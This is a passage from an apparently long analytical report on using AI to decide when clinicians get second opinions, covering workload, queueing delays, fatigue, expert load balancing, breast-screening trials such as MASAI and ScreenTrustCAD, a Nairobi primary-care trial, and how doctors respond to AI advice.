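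| Second opinion on every serious disagreement | +6.67% |

The false-alarm rate affects the amount of human work far more than any other factor. Interpolating between the results suggests that the new display stops saving work at a false-alarm rate of about 5%. The detection rate has little effect, and a model that misses 70% of disagreements saves more work than one that misses 5%. A hospital that chose its model by workload alone would therefore pick one that is bad at finding disagreements.

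The estimated time for second opinions looks too low. Requesting one for every serious disagreement adds about 3.6 seconds per X-ray. The table of findings implies about one disagreement per X-ray, so if half were serious, each second opinion would take about seven seconds. If a colleague needed 30 seconds for each, workload would rise by nearly half instead of 6.67%. At the default of 5%, workload would still fall by about 3%, so the main result doesn't depend on very quick second readers.

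Other limits are harder to correct for. The researchers had no disagreement model, so they simulated one with weighted coin flips, which made it equally accurate for every patient and finding. They did the same for the model that rates the tool's answers. The penalties assigned to each action were reasonable guesses, and the default saving is only about a second and a half per X-ray. One radiologist labelled more than 99% of the cases, after seeing the tool's answers, so the disagreement rate reflects one person's habits and may be lower than it would be for independent readings. The study had no correct answers to compare with, so it did not measure accuracy. Sanchez and colleagues advise against using the design elsewhere without repeating the analysis on local data.

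### Settling the disagreements

Settling a disagreement takes extra work, which a simple count of flags doesn't include. Recent breast-screening studies have measured that work. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, replaced the second of two human readers with AI for 45,602 past examinations at two London centres. Pairs of readers then settled the cases that needed arbitration.

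In Warren and colleagues' study, the number of initial human readings fell by 46%, but arbitrations rose by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283. Arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrates only disagreements. They rose by only 22% at the centre that arbitrates every recommendation to call a woman back, because it already arbitrated many more cases. Warren and colleagues estimated that total reading time fell by 40%, assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading, although their totals imply about 34%. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, estimated a fall of 32.1% across five screening services. These studies used AI to remove a human reading, but an asking rule adds one, so any arbitrations come on top of the extra readings.

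Suppose that each flag in the opening example leads to one reading by a colleague, and each real disagreement to an arbitration that takes as long as five readings. At a false-alarm rate of 3%, the 800 flags and 520 arbitrations take as long as 3,400 readings. At 10%, the total is 4,055. The number of flags rises by 82% but the work by only 19%, because a false alarm needs no arbitration. A hospital with slow arbitration should therefore worry less about false alarms than it would if it only counted flags, and more about whether arbitration corrects enough errors to justify the time it takes.

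False alarms may also take less time than an ordinary reading. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, about 90% of the extra reviews that AI prompted took no longer than a routine one. A stricter threshold would have cut the extra reviews from 1,345 to 896 but missed one of the 11 extra cancers detected.

Estimates of human work made before deployment can be badly wrong. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* warns that simulations on past data may underestimate the amount of arbitration. Kelly and colleagues ran their AI at two screening services in 2023 without letting it affect care. With thresholds based on 2016 data, it would have called back 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. After about two weeks the researchers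 made the thresholds stricter, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. If the AI's recommendations had gone to arbitration, the services would have had unexpected extra work during those two weeks.

### Waiting for an answer

Requests also have to wait for a colleague to be free, and the wait grows much faster than the number of requests. Bartolucci and Vivo use a standard formula from queueing theory for tasks that arrive at random:

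average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × average time per task

Here ρ is the share of the available time that the tasks take up, and c² is the variance of the task lengths divided by the square of their average.

Suppose a second opinion takes five minutes on average, with c² = 1, and that 800 requests take up half of the time set aside for them. Patients then wait five minutes on average. If the false-alarm rate rises to 10%, the number of requests rises by 82% to 1,455. These requests take up 91% of the time, and the average wait is about 50 minutes, ten times as long as before.

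The wait also depends on how much second opinions vary in length. If every one took exactly five minutes, the 50-minute wait would halve. If nine in ten took two minutes and the tenth led to a 32-minute discussion, the average would still be five minutes, but the wait would be about 106. In an example from Bartolucci and Vivo, AI assistance cuts the average task from 60 minutes to 51 but occasionally leaves errors that take a long time to repair. This makes waits longer than without AI unless more than about three tasks arrive every four hours. A department that logs only the average time per second opinion would miss the effect of this variation.

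A tool can ask for fewer reviews when the queue is long, as in the earlier example of the team that checks AI drafts. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* derives the best rule for sending questions to an expert, which weighs the tool's expected error against the expert's time and the delay to other questions. In the simulations, the penalty is 1 for an error, 0.25 for an expert's review, and 0.03 for each round a question waits, and the experts finish a question in about one round out of three. Without the waiting penalty, the tool would send any question it had less than a 75% chance of answering correctly. With it, that limit is at most 69% and falls as the queue grows, until the tool sends none once eight questions are waiting.

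Accounting for the queue greatly improved results when questions piled up, but made no difference when experts answered each one before the next arrived. The paper assumes that experts are always right, so it probably overstates how often a hospital should ask.

### Interruptions and tiredness

Giving a second opinion interrupts a colleague's other work. *Optimizing Radiology Workflow* cites a study in which radiologists were already interrupted about every 12 minutes, for two and a half minutes on average. According to *Managing Interruptions to Improve Diagnostic Decision-Making*, one study found that radiology residents were 12% more likely to make a diagnostic error in a report when someone had interrupted them.

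Such an error harms a different patient from the one whose X-ray prompted the request, so a study of second opinions could easily miss it. Suppose the colleague normally makes an error in 4% of reports. If each request interrupts one report and raises that rate by 12%, to about 4.5%, 100 requests cause about half an extra error. In the earlier cost example, 100 requests at the asking threshold of 10% prevent 2.5 errors, so interruptions would cancel about a fifth of the benefit and raise the threshold to about 12%. The true effect may be smaller, since interruptions are probably most common on busy shifts, when errors would be more likely anyway. Hospitals can avoid most of the problem by putting requests in a list that colleagues read between their own cases, and interrupting them only for urgent requests.

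The evidence on tiredness is mixed. The review *Diagnostic error and bias in the department of radiology* cites studies that found more errors on night shifts, especially after midnight. But *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs* found no significant difference between morning, evening and night shifts. It covered 1,006 X-rays with 99 errors, too few to rule out a moderate difference. The amount of work may matter more than the hour. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* cites an estimate that doubling reading speed raises the risk of a missed finding by 25%.

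The workload limits in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* are one way to prevent this kind of overload. The system decides whether the person or the AI gets the next case based on the image and the number of cases it has already given the person. In the simulation, the person's accuracy rises briefly during a warm-up and then falls along an S-shaped curve. The person's share of cases has a lower and an upper limit, for example 55% and 65%. During training, a penalty on giving cases to the person grows whenever the share exceeds the upper limit, and an opposite penalty grows whenever it drops below the lower one.

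The researchers scored each method by its accuracy across all possible divisions of work between AI and person. On everyday pictures, with fatigue patterns it had not trained on, the new system scored 79.7 when the person hardly tired, compared with 77.3 for the best older method. With normal fatigue, the scores were 76.2 and 71.6. The gain on slides of colon tissue was smaller, 84.1 against 83.2. All the people in these tests were simulated, although one test used a fatigue curve from real mammogram readers. Those readers at first recalled 78% of the cases they should have, but only 66% after 100 readings.

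In this model, only the cases that the system hands over make the person tired. That doesn't fit a radiologist who reads her own worklist all day and answers a few requests in between. A rule for when to ask her would have to count all her readings. Since the requests add little to her fatigue, the rule would mostly be a way to time them according to how tired she already is.

### When one expert gets most of the requests

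The total amount of human work can also look manageable while one person has too much. In *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025) trained a system to divide slides of colon tissue between software and three pathologists, who were 91%, 87% and 99% accurate. Without workload limits, the most accurate pathologist received 46.27% of all slides, or 62% of those that went to a human.

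Suppose three colleagues each have time for 400 second opinions and the tool makes 800 requests. Together they could give 1,200, but if one of them receives 62% of the requests, she gets about 495. Her queue keeps growing while the others have time to spare. Nguyen and colleagues add that this is unfair where radiologists earn a fixed salary, because the more accurate ones get more work for the same pay.

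The method sets a lower and an upper limit on each expert's share of the cases. For each training case, the system estimates the probability that each expert is the right one to choose. If an expert's average probability exceeds her upper limit, the system multiplies all her probabilities by a single factor below 1, then rescales so that the probabilities for each case sum to 1 again. It then trains on the adjusted probabilities.

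For example, suppose the system would choose expert A with probability 0.9 for one slide and 0.6 for another, and expert B otherwise. A's average share is 0.75. To lower it to 0.5, the system multiplies A's probabilities by 0.27, then rescales so that A's and B's probabilities add up to 1 for each slide. A's probabilities become 0.71 and 0.29, so A keeps the first slide, where her advantage was larger, and B gets the second.

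Balancing the work among the three pathologists cut the best one's share from 46.27% to 26.40% and lowered accuracy from 97.42% to 96.35%. With only the two weaker pathologists, balancing lowered accuracy by 0.44 percentage points. With all three, the unbalanced system would lose its advantage if the extra work lowered the best pathologist's accuracy from 99% to about 96.7%, which seems quite possible given how much she would be reading. On another set of images, balancing improved accuracy, because the experts who did best on the training images were not reliably the best on new ones.

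An alternative is to penalise the tool more for asking a busy expert, but the right penalty can be hard to find. Nguyen and colleagues tried a similar approach, penalising the software for departing from a target of keeping 20% of cases. It kept no cases with a small penalty and all of them with a large one, and a systematic search in between failed to find a penalty that met the target. *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts* (2024) also builds the limit into training. It reports that models trained under different limits behave differently when someone adjusts the threshold afterwards.

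These limits hold on average over the training cases, so a colleague could still get too many requests in one afternoon. A hospital would also need a daily maximum for each colleague. When the most suitable colleague has reached her maximum, the tool should apply the asking threshold to the next most suitable one, who may not be worth asking.

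## Trials in which software decided which cases got a second look

Most of the workload figures so far come from simulations or past records. The largest trial in which software chose cases for a second reading as they arrived is MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), which ran at four breast-screening sites in southwest Sweden in 2021 and 2022. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, commercial software decided whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram.

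### How MASAI chose the number of readers

The software gave each mammogram a cancer risk score from 1 to 10. Mammograms that scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those that scored 10 went to two. The vendor had calibrated the software to give each score to about a tenth of mammograms, but only 7.2% scored 10, so scores of 10 led to over a quarter fewer second readings than expected. The software failed to score 0.7% of the mammograms, and these also went to two radiologists.

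The software also showed radiologists the risk score in their worklist and marked suspicious areas when the score was 8 or above. Radiologists had instructions to turn on the marks only after reading the image themselves, and to recall every woman in the top 1% of risk for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They used this exception often, recalling only 38.9% of that group.

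The same 16 radiologists read for both groups. Before each session, they rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read. This makes it unlikely that one group had better readers, but the readers always knew which group they were reading for.

| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
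| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |

Screening found cancer at a 29% higher rate in the AI group (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), with 44.2% fewer readings and almost no increase in false alarms. The reading totals seem to include consensus meetings, in which two radiologists reassessed a difficult case together. One reading for each woman, an extra one for each woman with a score of 10 or no score, and two for each consensus meeting add up to 61,257, almost exactly the published total. The 44% reduction is therefore more realistic than one that counts only initial readings.

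Denmark's screening programme had similar results outside a trial. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that AI-assisted reading there raised detection from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 women and cut the readers' workload by 33.5%.

### The cancers that appeared later

To judge whether readers missed fewer dangerous cancers, the number of interval cancers is a better measure than the number of cancers found at screening. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years if no further screening is due. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.92) and 1.76 in the control group (1.42 to 2.15).

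The interval cancer rate with AI support was 0.88 times the rate with standard double reading, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial was designed to test whether AI support would raise the rate by no more than 20%, and the upper limit of 1.18 is only just within that margin. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports a reduction of 0.21 per 1,000 women, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. In *AI support in breast cancer screening*, Lund University announced the result as "Fewer missed cancer cases", based on 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without. A difference of 11 could easily be chance. The trial is good evidence that selective second reading with AI support was not much worse than reading everything twice, but weak evidence that it prevented interval cancers.

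Sensitivity, counting interval cancers as missed, was 80.5% in the AI group (76.4% to 84.2%) and 73.8% in the control group (68.9% to 78.3%). Specificity was 98.5% in both. About 70% of the gain in sensitivity came from finding more cancers at screening, and the rest from having fewer interval cancers. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the control group did, its sensitivity would still have been 338/431, or 78.4%.

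The AI group had 420 cancers in total and the control group 355, although randomisation should have made the two groups nearly equal. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 50 trials. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening round, in which case the women were diagnosed earlier. Others might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest grade of in situ cancer, the kind most likely to be harmless, which makes this second explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

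### Did the routing find the extra cancers?

Routing is unlikely to have raised detection by itself, because sending a mammogram to one radiologist instead of two removes a chance to spot a tumour. Under the protocol, no woman in the AI group had more initial readings than she would have had in the control group, and most had one fewer. The extra cancers found must have come mainly from the help the software gave through its marks, its scores and the instruction about the riskiest 1%, though luck may have contributed.

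*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, describes AI-STREAM, a Korean study in a programme where one radiologist reads each mammogram. Detection was 5.70 per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.01 without it, a 13.8% increase, even though the software did not route any cases. The review also averages the results of AI-STREAM, MASAI and a third trial, but advises against using the average because the trials were designed to answer different questions.

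Hernström and colleagues suggest that the scores worked partly by changing how radiologists read. Radiologists may look harder at a mammogram they know is high-risk, and be slower to recall a woman over a trivial finding if they know her mammogram is low-risk. Hernström and colleagues also suspect that the readers got better at using the software over time. The increase in detection was 20% among the first 80,000 women and 29% overall, which implies roughly 60% among the last 26,000. But this difference could be due to chance, because the last group had only about 150 cancers.

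The routing in MASAI may have missed some cancers that a second reader would have found. In the Dutch screening data discussed earlier, second readers found one more cancer for about every 1,200 women whom the first reader had cleared. About 48,900 women in MASAI had only one reading, so second readings would have found roughly 40 more cancers at the same rate. The true number is probably lower, because the software had already sent the riskiest mammograms to two readers and the single readers had its help. Still, AI-supported double reading for everyone might have found more cancers than MASAI did, though it would have required nearly twice the work.

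A trial with four groups could separate the effect of routing from the effect of showing readers the software's marks and scores. Some women would have two readers, and the others would have a second reader only if the software selected their case. Under each arrangement, readers would see the marks and scores for half the women. The effect of routing would be the difference between the two arrangements when readers had the same help.

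MASAI also can't show how much the 3,800 second readings requested by the software were worth, because it compared selective second reading only with a second reading for every woman. It had no group in which every woman got only one AI-supported reading, and no group in which the same number of second readings went to randomly chosen mammograms.

### Cancer risk is not predicted disagreement

The score used in MASAI estimates the risk of cancer, which can differ a great deal from the chance that two radiologists would disagree. A large, obvious tumour scores 10 and is therefore read twice, although any two radiologists would recall the woman. A shadow in dense tissue might score 5 and be read only once, although radiologists would often disagree about it.

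But that doesn't make predicted disagreement the better guide. Suppose a radiologist has cleared two women, and a model gives these invented estimates.

| Mammogram | Chance of cancer | Chance that a colleague would disagree |
|---|---|---|
| A few faint specks of calcium | 2% | 10% |
| Overlapping dense tissue | 0.05% | 20% |

A rule based only on disagreement would send the dense tissue for a second reading first. But a colleague who disagrees can correct a missed cancer only if cancer is present. The share of disagreements that correct an error, r in the earlier formula, therefore can't exceed the chance of cancer divided by the chance of disagreement. This limit is 20% for the specks and 0.25% for the dense tissue. A second reading of the specks could prevent up to 40 times as many missed cancers as a second reading of the dense tissue.

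In screening, where cancer is rare and a miss is much worse than a false alarm, a cancer score may therefore be better for choosing which mammograms get a second reading than a disagreement model with a single average value of r. Like Chow's rule, however, a cancer score doesn't account for what the colleague can see. The ideal score for a cleared mammogram would estimate the chance both that the woman has cancer and that a colleague would catch it. MASAI tested only one kind of score, so its results can't show which kind comes closer to this ideal.

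### When AI replaces one of the two readers

In another design, AI replaces one of the two radiologists who read each mammogram, and radiologists review the mammogram again if either reader reports something abnormal. Both readings already exist, so no model has to predict a disagreement.

Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues tested this at a Stockholm hospital in the ScreenTrustCAD study, reported in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (2023). Two radiologists and an AI system each read the mammograms of 55,581 women without seeing the others' verdicts. If any of the three found a mammogram abnormal, as happened for 6,002 women (10.8%), two radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. Since every woman had all three readings, the researchers could work out which cancers each combination of readers would have found.

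| Initial readers | Cancers found |
|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 261 |
| AI alone | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 269 |

One radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (95% confidence interval 0% to 9%). Unlike in ordinary screening, the AI may have helped the pair of radiologists too, because the radiologists in the discussion could see its score and marks for every case, including those that only a radiologist had flagged. The true sensitivity of any combination can't be calculated from this study, because women whom all three readers cleared had no further tests.

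The AI halved the number of initial human readings, but arbitration took up some of the time saved, as in the London study of AI as a second reader. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* cites a 38% rise in arbitration in ScreenTrustCAD. It also cites an evaluation by Marinovich and colleagues (2023) in a BreastScreen cohort, where total human readings fell by 41% and arbitration rose by 11%.

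More examinations can go to consensus even if the AI flags no more mammograms than a radiologist does. A Norwegian simulation from 2022, *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms*, used past data on 122,969 examinations and set the AI to flag 5.8% of them, the average rate for individual radiologists. Replacing one of the two radiologists with the AI would have raised the share of examinations sent to consensus from 8.8% to 10.4%.

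The increase occurs because the AI and the radiologist flag the same images less often than two radiologists do. If two radiologists each flag 5.8% of images, and 8.8% are flagged by at least one of them, then 2.8% are flagged by both. When one reader is an AI, the overlap is only 1.2%. This difference can be useful, since the AI can find cancers that a second radiologist would miss, but it also leaves more disagreements to settle.

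How well those extra flags work depends on the people who decide whether to act on them. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues report in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* that the women whom radiologists recalled after the discussion were more likely to have cancer if the AI had flagged the mammogram than if a radiologist had. The AI's flags may have been more accurate, or the radiologists may have demanded stronger evidence before acting on one.

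Some proposals would go further and leave many mammograms without any human reader. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study of 30,724 past examinations in which triage could have cut human readings by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. A programme that keeps one radiologist on every mammogram can save at most 50% of initial readings compared with double reading. Saving 70% requires software to clear at least 40% of the women by itself, which never happens when the software only decides whether to ask for a second opinion.

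### A first opinion from AI that lowered accuracy

The cancer-enriched study was a smaller experiment in Strasbourg with 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Either an AI system or one of five radiologists read a mammogram first and marked suspicious areas. One of four other radiologists then saw the marks and made the final decision alone. Each of these four radiologists read all 220 mammograms.

Final decisions were correct for 80.8% of breasts when AI read first and 85.0% when a radiologist read first. Sensitivity was 85.2% with AI first and 90.7% with a radiologist first, and specificity was 79.5% and 83.6%, respectively. Some of these figures appear in the paper's abstract as results for the first readers, but the results section shows that they describe the final decisions.

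The main cause was the AI's threshold. The researchers had set it so that the AI would find about as many cancers as the radiologists, and at that threshold its specificity was 71.5%, compared with 84.5% for the radiologists who read first. The second readers closed about two-thirds of this gap. When the first verdict was wrong, their odds of reaching the right decision were about twice as high if it had come from AI. They also rejected 13 correct AI findings of cancer.

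These percentages are a poor guide to ordinary screening, because the radiologists had no earlier mammograms for comparison and nearly four in ten women had cancer. Even after the researchers reweighted the results to a cancer rate of 0.6%, the recall rate was 20.8% with AI first and 16.8% with a radiologist first, compared with about 2% in MASAI. The comparison between the two arrangements is still useful, because random assignment decided who read first. It shows that a second reader may only partly repair the harm from a poorly chosen AI threshold.

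### Software as the second opinion in Nairobi

Clinicians in many clinics have no colleague to ask for a second opinion. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of software that gives the second opinion itself. The trial ran in 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi between April and July 2025. It included 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and see patients on their own. The researchers randomly chose 52 of them to receive the software, called AI Consult.

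The tool uses GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to check the notes automatically while the clinical officer fills in the patient's record. The model returns green for no problem, yellow for a minor one and red for a critical one, following written instructions that define minor and critical problems with examples. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose, whose raised heart rate triggered a yellow alert. The officer, who had taken the illness for a cold, listened to the boy's heart and heard a murmur. A specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

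The tool obtains a second opinion for every patient, rather than predicting whether one would differ, and interrupts only when that opinion finds a problem. This is affordable because the model costs about four cents per patient. Predicting disagreement is worthwhile when checking for it takes an expert's time, but here the second reader is software, and what is scarce is the attention of the clinician who receives the alerts. The officer in the Michigan Public report found the advice helpful about half the time.

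Six Kenyan family physicians graded the notes from 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.36) and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan (1.25 to 2.34). Agweyu and colleagues cite an earlier study of about 40,000 visits in the same network, which also found fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment with an almost identical tool. But ratings of notes can overstate improvements in care, because officers could copy the tool's suggestions into the record. The trial found no clear difference in how often officers prescribed antibiotics correctly or diagnosed high blood pressure.

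The physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases, and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%. The officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The physicians considered the officers' response justified in 28.4% of cases, so the advice led to fewer corrections than it could have.

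The trial did not show that patients benefited. Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officer had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officer did not. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public reports this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with the tool.

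Some adjustment was sensible, because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. But a result that changes direction after adjustment and still isn't significant is weak evidence of a benefit.

The trial was large enough to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, a large effect to expect from an alert. A co-author told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. The researchers say newer models may reason better than the version they tested.

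### No direct test of a disagreement threshold

No published trial appears to have tested a threshold on predicted disagreement. MASAI selected cases by cancer risk, ScreenTrustCAD by abnormal readings, and the Nairobi tool by problems in the notes. The closest study is the chest X-ray simulation from Vietnam, which also simulated the disagreement model.

A useful first test could reuse data from ScreenTrustCAD, which has, for nearly every woman, an AI cancer score and readings from two radiologists who didn't see each other's verdicts. Researchers could train a disagreement model on data from some of the women. For the rest, they could use the model and the cancer score separately to select the same number of second readings, then count how many additional cancers each set found. Only a new trial could show whether radiologists read a case differently when they know that a colleague will,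 or won't, check it.

| Study | What triggered the extra look | Comparison | Accuracy | Human work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Cancer risk score of 10 | Two radiologists for every mammogram | 29% higher cancer detection; sensitivity 80.5% against 73.8%; same specificity | 44% fewer readings |
| ScreenTrustCAD | Abnormal reading by the radiologist or AI | Two radiologists | 4% more cancers found | Half the initial readings; 38% more arbitration |
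| Cancer-enriched study | None, since a second radiologist reviewed every case | A radiologist as first reader instead of AI | 80.8% of final decisions right, against 85.0% | One human reading instead of two |
| Nairobi trial | Problem that software found in the notes | Same records system without the tool | Better-rated diagnoses and plans; no significant change in treatment failures | Median visit of 11 minutes in both groups |

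## How people respond to a second opinion and to its absence

In the Nairobi trial, physicians rated most of the software's critical alerts as safe and appropriate, but the clinical officers fully followed only a fifth of them. Similarly, even if a tool correctly predicts that a radiologist's colleague would disagree with her and requests his opinion, she may ignore him when he is right or give in to him when he is wrong. If he often contradicts the tool, she may also stop trusting it on cases where it is right. Her reactions determine r, the chance that a disagreement corrects her decision, and w, the chance that it spoils her decision.

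### What people did with a peer's answer

*Does More Advice Help?* (2024) reports three experiments that measured these reactions separately. Crowd workers judged whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative. An AI model recommended an answer for each review and was right on 15. In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 428 people to see the AI's answer alone or with a peer's. The peers came from a group of 34 workers who had judged the same reviews without seeing the AI's answers. Of those who saw a peer's answer, some saw answers from the three peers who agreed with the AI most often, some from three who agreed about half the time, and some from the three who agreed least.

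The last two columns of the table show how far each group differs from the people who saw only the AI's answer, measured in standard deviations (Cohen's d), where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium. The two columns on how often peers were right follow from the agreement rates in the paper.

| Peers' agreement with the AI | Peers were right | Peers were right when they contradicted the AI | Following wrong AI advice | Rejecting right AI advice |
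|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | 72% | 43% | −0.26 | +0.14 |
| 50% | 52% | 27% | −0.31 | +0.17 |
| 30% | 42% | 26% | −0.44 | +0.22 |

Every kind of peer made people less likely to follow the AI, both when it was wrong and when it was right. The share of correct decisions did not change significantly. Peers who frequently disagreed with the AI had the largest effect in both cases, but they were also the least accurate, so the experiment can't separate the effect of frequent disagreement from that of bad advice. Even the most accurate peers were wrong in most of the cases where they contradicted the AI.

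People barely distinguished correct dissent from mistaken dissent. According to the paper's statistical model, a typical participant who saw only the AI's answer followed it 87% of the time when it was right and 79% when it was wrong. When one of the more agreeable peers dissented, these figures fell to 67% and 55%. Dissent therefore lowered the rate by 20 percentage points when it was mistaken and 24 when it was correct.

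Participants also lost trust in the AI on reviews where the peer agreed with it. When the AI was wrong and the peer agreed with it, people followed the AI 64% to 71% of the time, compared with 79% when they saw no peer. The researchers suggest that people judged the AI by how often peers agreed with it overall. A radiologist who often sees colleagues contradict a tool could also come to distrust it, even if the tool is usually right.

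Whether second opinions help depends on how often the AI is right. Adding the most agreeable peers made people about 12 percentage points less likely to follow wrong advice and about 6 points more likely to reject right advice. If people kept reacting this way, second opinions would improve decisions only where the AI was right less than about two-thirds of the time. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, showing a second opinion on every case would lower accuracy by about 5 points. Requesting one only on cases where the AI was right 60% of the time would raise accuracy on those cases by about 1 point. This supports asking selectively, as long as the selected cases are ones where the AI is likely to be wrong.

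In the second experiment, with 516 people, some participants were told that the second opinion came from another AI model, but this made no significant difference to how they used it. Second opinions again led people to reject correct advice more often, and accuracy fell significantly in two of the four groups that saw them.

In the third experiment, 336 people either saw only the AI's answer or could also click a button to request a peer's. Only 75 clicked it. They requested a second opinion almost as often when the AI was right as when it was wrong (47% against 51% of reviews if the peers were agreeable, and 37% against 43% if they were not). The researchers matched the 31 people who had consulted agreeable peers with similar people who had no button. Those who consulted a peer followed wrong advice less often (47% against 61%) and did not reject significantly more right advice. They were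 accurate 73% of the time, against 69% for those without the button, but the difference could be chance. With the least agreeable peers, the benefit disappeared because people also rejected more right advice. People who request second opinions may be more sceptical of AI to begin with, and matching them on traits such as age and education doesn't rule this out.

Participants in the first experiment were given about 5,800 words of film reviews and finished in a median of 176 seconds, so most can't have read them properly. People who skim have little basis for deciding which adviser is right. A radiologist who has studied the image may do much better, so the experiments are more useful as a warning than as an estimate of r and w in a hospital.

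### How doctors respond to an AI that contradicts them

Doctors seem able to tell good advice from bad to some extent. In *Calibrating Reliance*, Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini combined six studies, conducted between 2021 and 2025, of more than 300 medical professionals. Participants read knee scans, spinal X-rays, heart tracings or endoscopy videos. They recorded a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer, and then gave a final diagnosis. Most of the studies simulated an AI that was about 80% accurate.

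Participants kept their first diagnosis 72% of the time when the AI contradicted it. The paper's measures of bias imply that they accepted a correct contradiction a little over a third of the time and an incorrect one about a sixth of the time. Because they were about twice as likely to accept a contradiction when it was correct, accuracy could rise in two of the studies even though the AI was less accurate than the average participant. The overall gain in accuracy was modest, 2 percentage points according to the abstract and 3.5 according to the results section.

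The paper's main figure, 28% "appropriate reliance", sounds worse than it is because, when a doctor and the AI are both right, the case counts as appropriate only if the doctor becomes more confident. A doctor who was already sure and stayed sure lowers the score. The 72% and the estimated acceptance rates are better guides to what a second opinion might achieve, though a colleague who can explain a reading may persuade more doctors than an AI can.

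Radiologists describe themselves as even harder to persuade. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who used software to look for bleeding in the brain. About half (50.8%) trusted the software when it agreed with them, but only two (3.1%) trusted it when it disagreed. Software that people trust only when it agrees with them can raise their confidence but can't correct their mistakes. The radiologists' distrust may have been reasonable, since only 18.5% found the rate of false alarms acceptable. Nearly a third said that frequent false alarms made them second-guess their decisions, and some comments described unnecessary consultations, which created work for colleagues.

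Radiologists' behavior can differ from what they say. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, the 2026 study of software for detecting blood clots in the lungs, covered 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists. Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the software reported in the first year, but only 12% by the second. As in the earlier monitoring of chest X-ray software, the researchers could not tell whether the drop was due to learning or over-reliance. Patient mortality stayed about the same.

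Individual responses also vary widely around the average. Some radiologists rejected half of the clots the software reported, while others accepted nearly all of them. Those who hovered over about a quarter of the software's alerts agreed with its reported clots 91% of the time. Agreement was 81% both among those who hovered over few alerts and among those who hovered over many. The researchers suggest that radiologists who hovered over few alerts bypassed the software, while those who hovered over many checked it carefully. A hospital that looked only at disagreement rates could not tell these two groups apart, though a second opinion might be useful to only one of them.

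### What people read into an unflagged case

When a tool usually flags doubtful cases, a radiologist may read the absence of a flag as approval. In the earlier example of 1,000 X-rays, with a 10% base rate of disputes, the tool flagged 160 cases. A colleague would still dispute 30 of the 840 unflagged cases, or 3.6%. An unflagged case is less likely than average to be disputed, but the tool has not confirmed that the answer is right.

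A small drop in attention on cases without a request could undo the benefit of the requests. With r − w at 0.25, the 70 disagreements among the flagged cases prevent about 17 errors. If the radiologist relaxed on the other 840 cases and her error rate there rose by one percentage point, she would make about eight more errors. A two-point rise would cancel nearly all the benefit. A study that covered only the cases with requests would miss these added errors.

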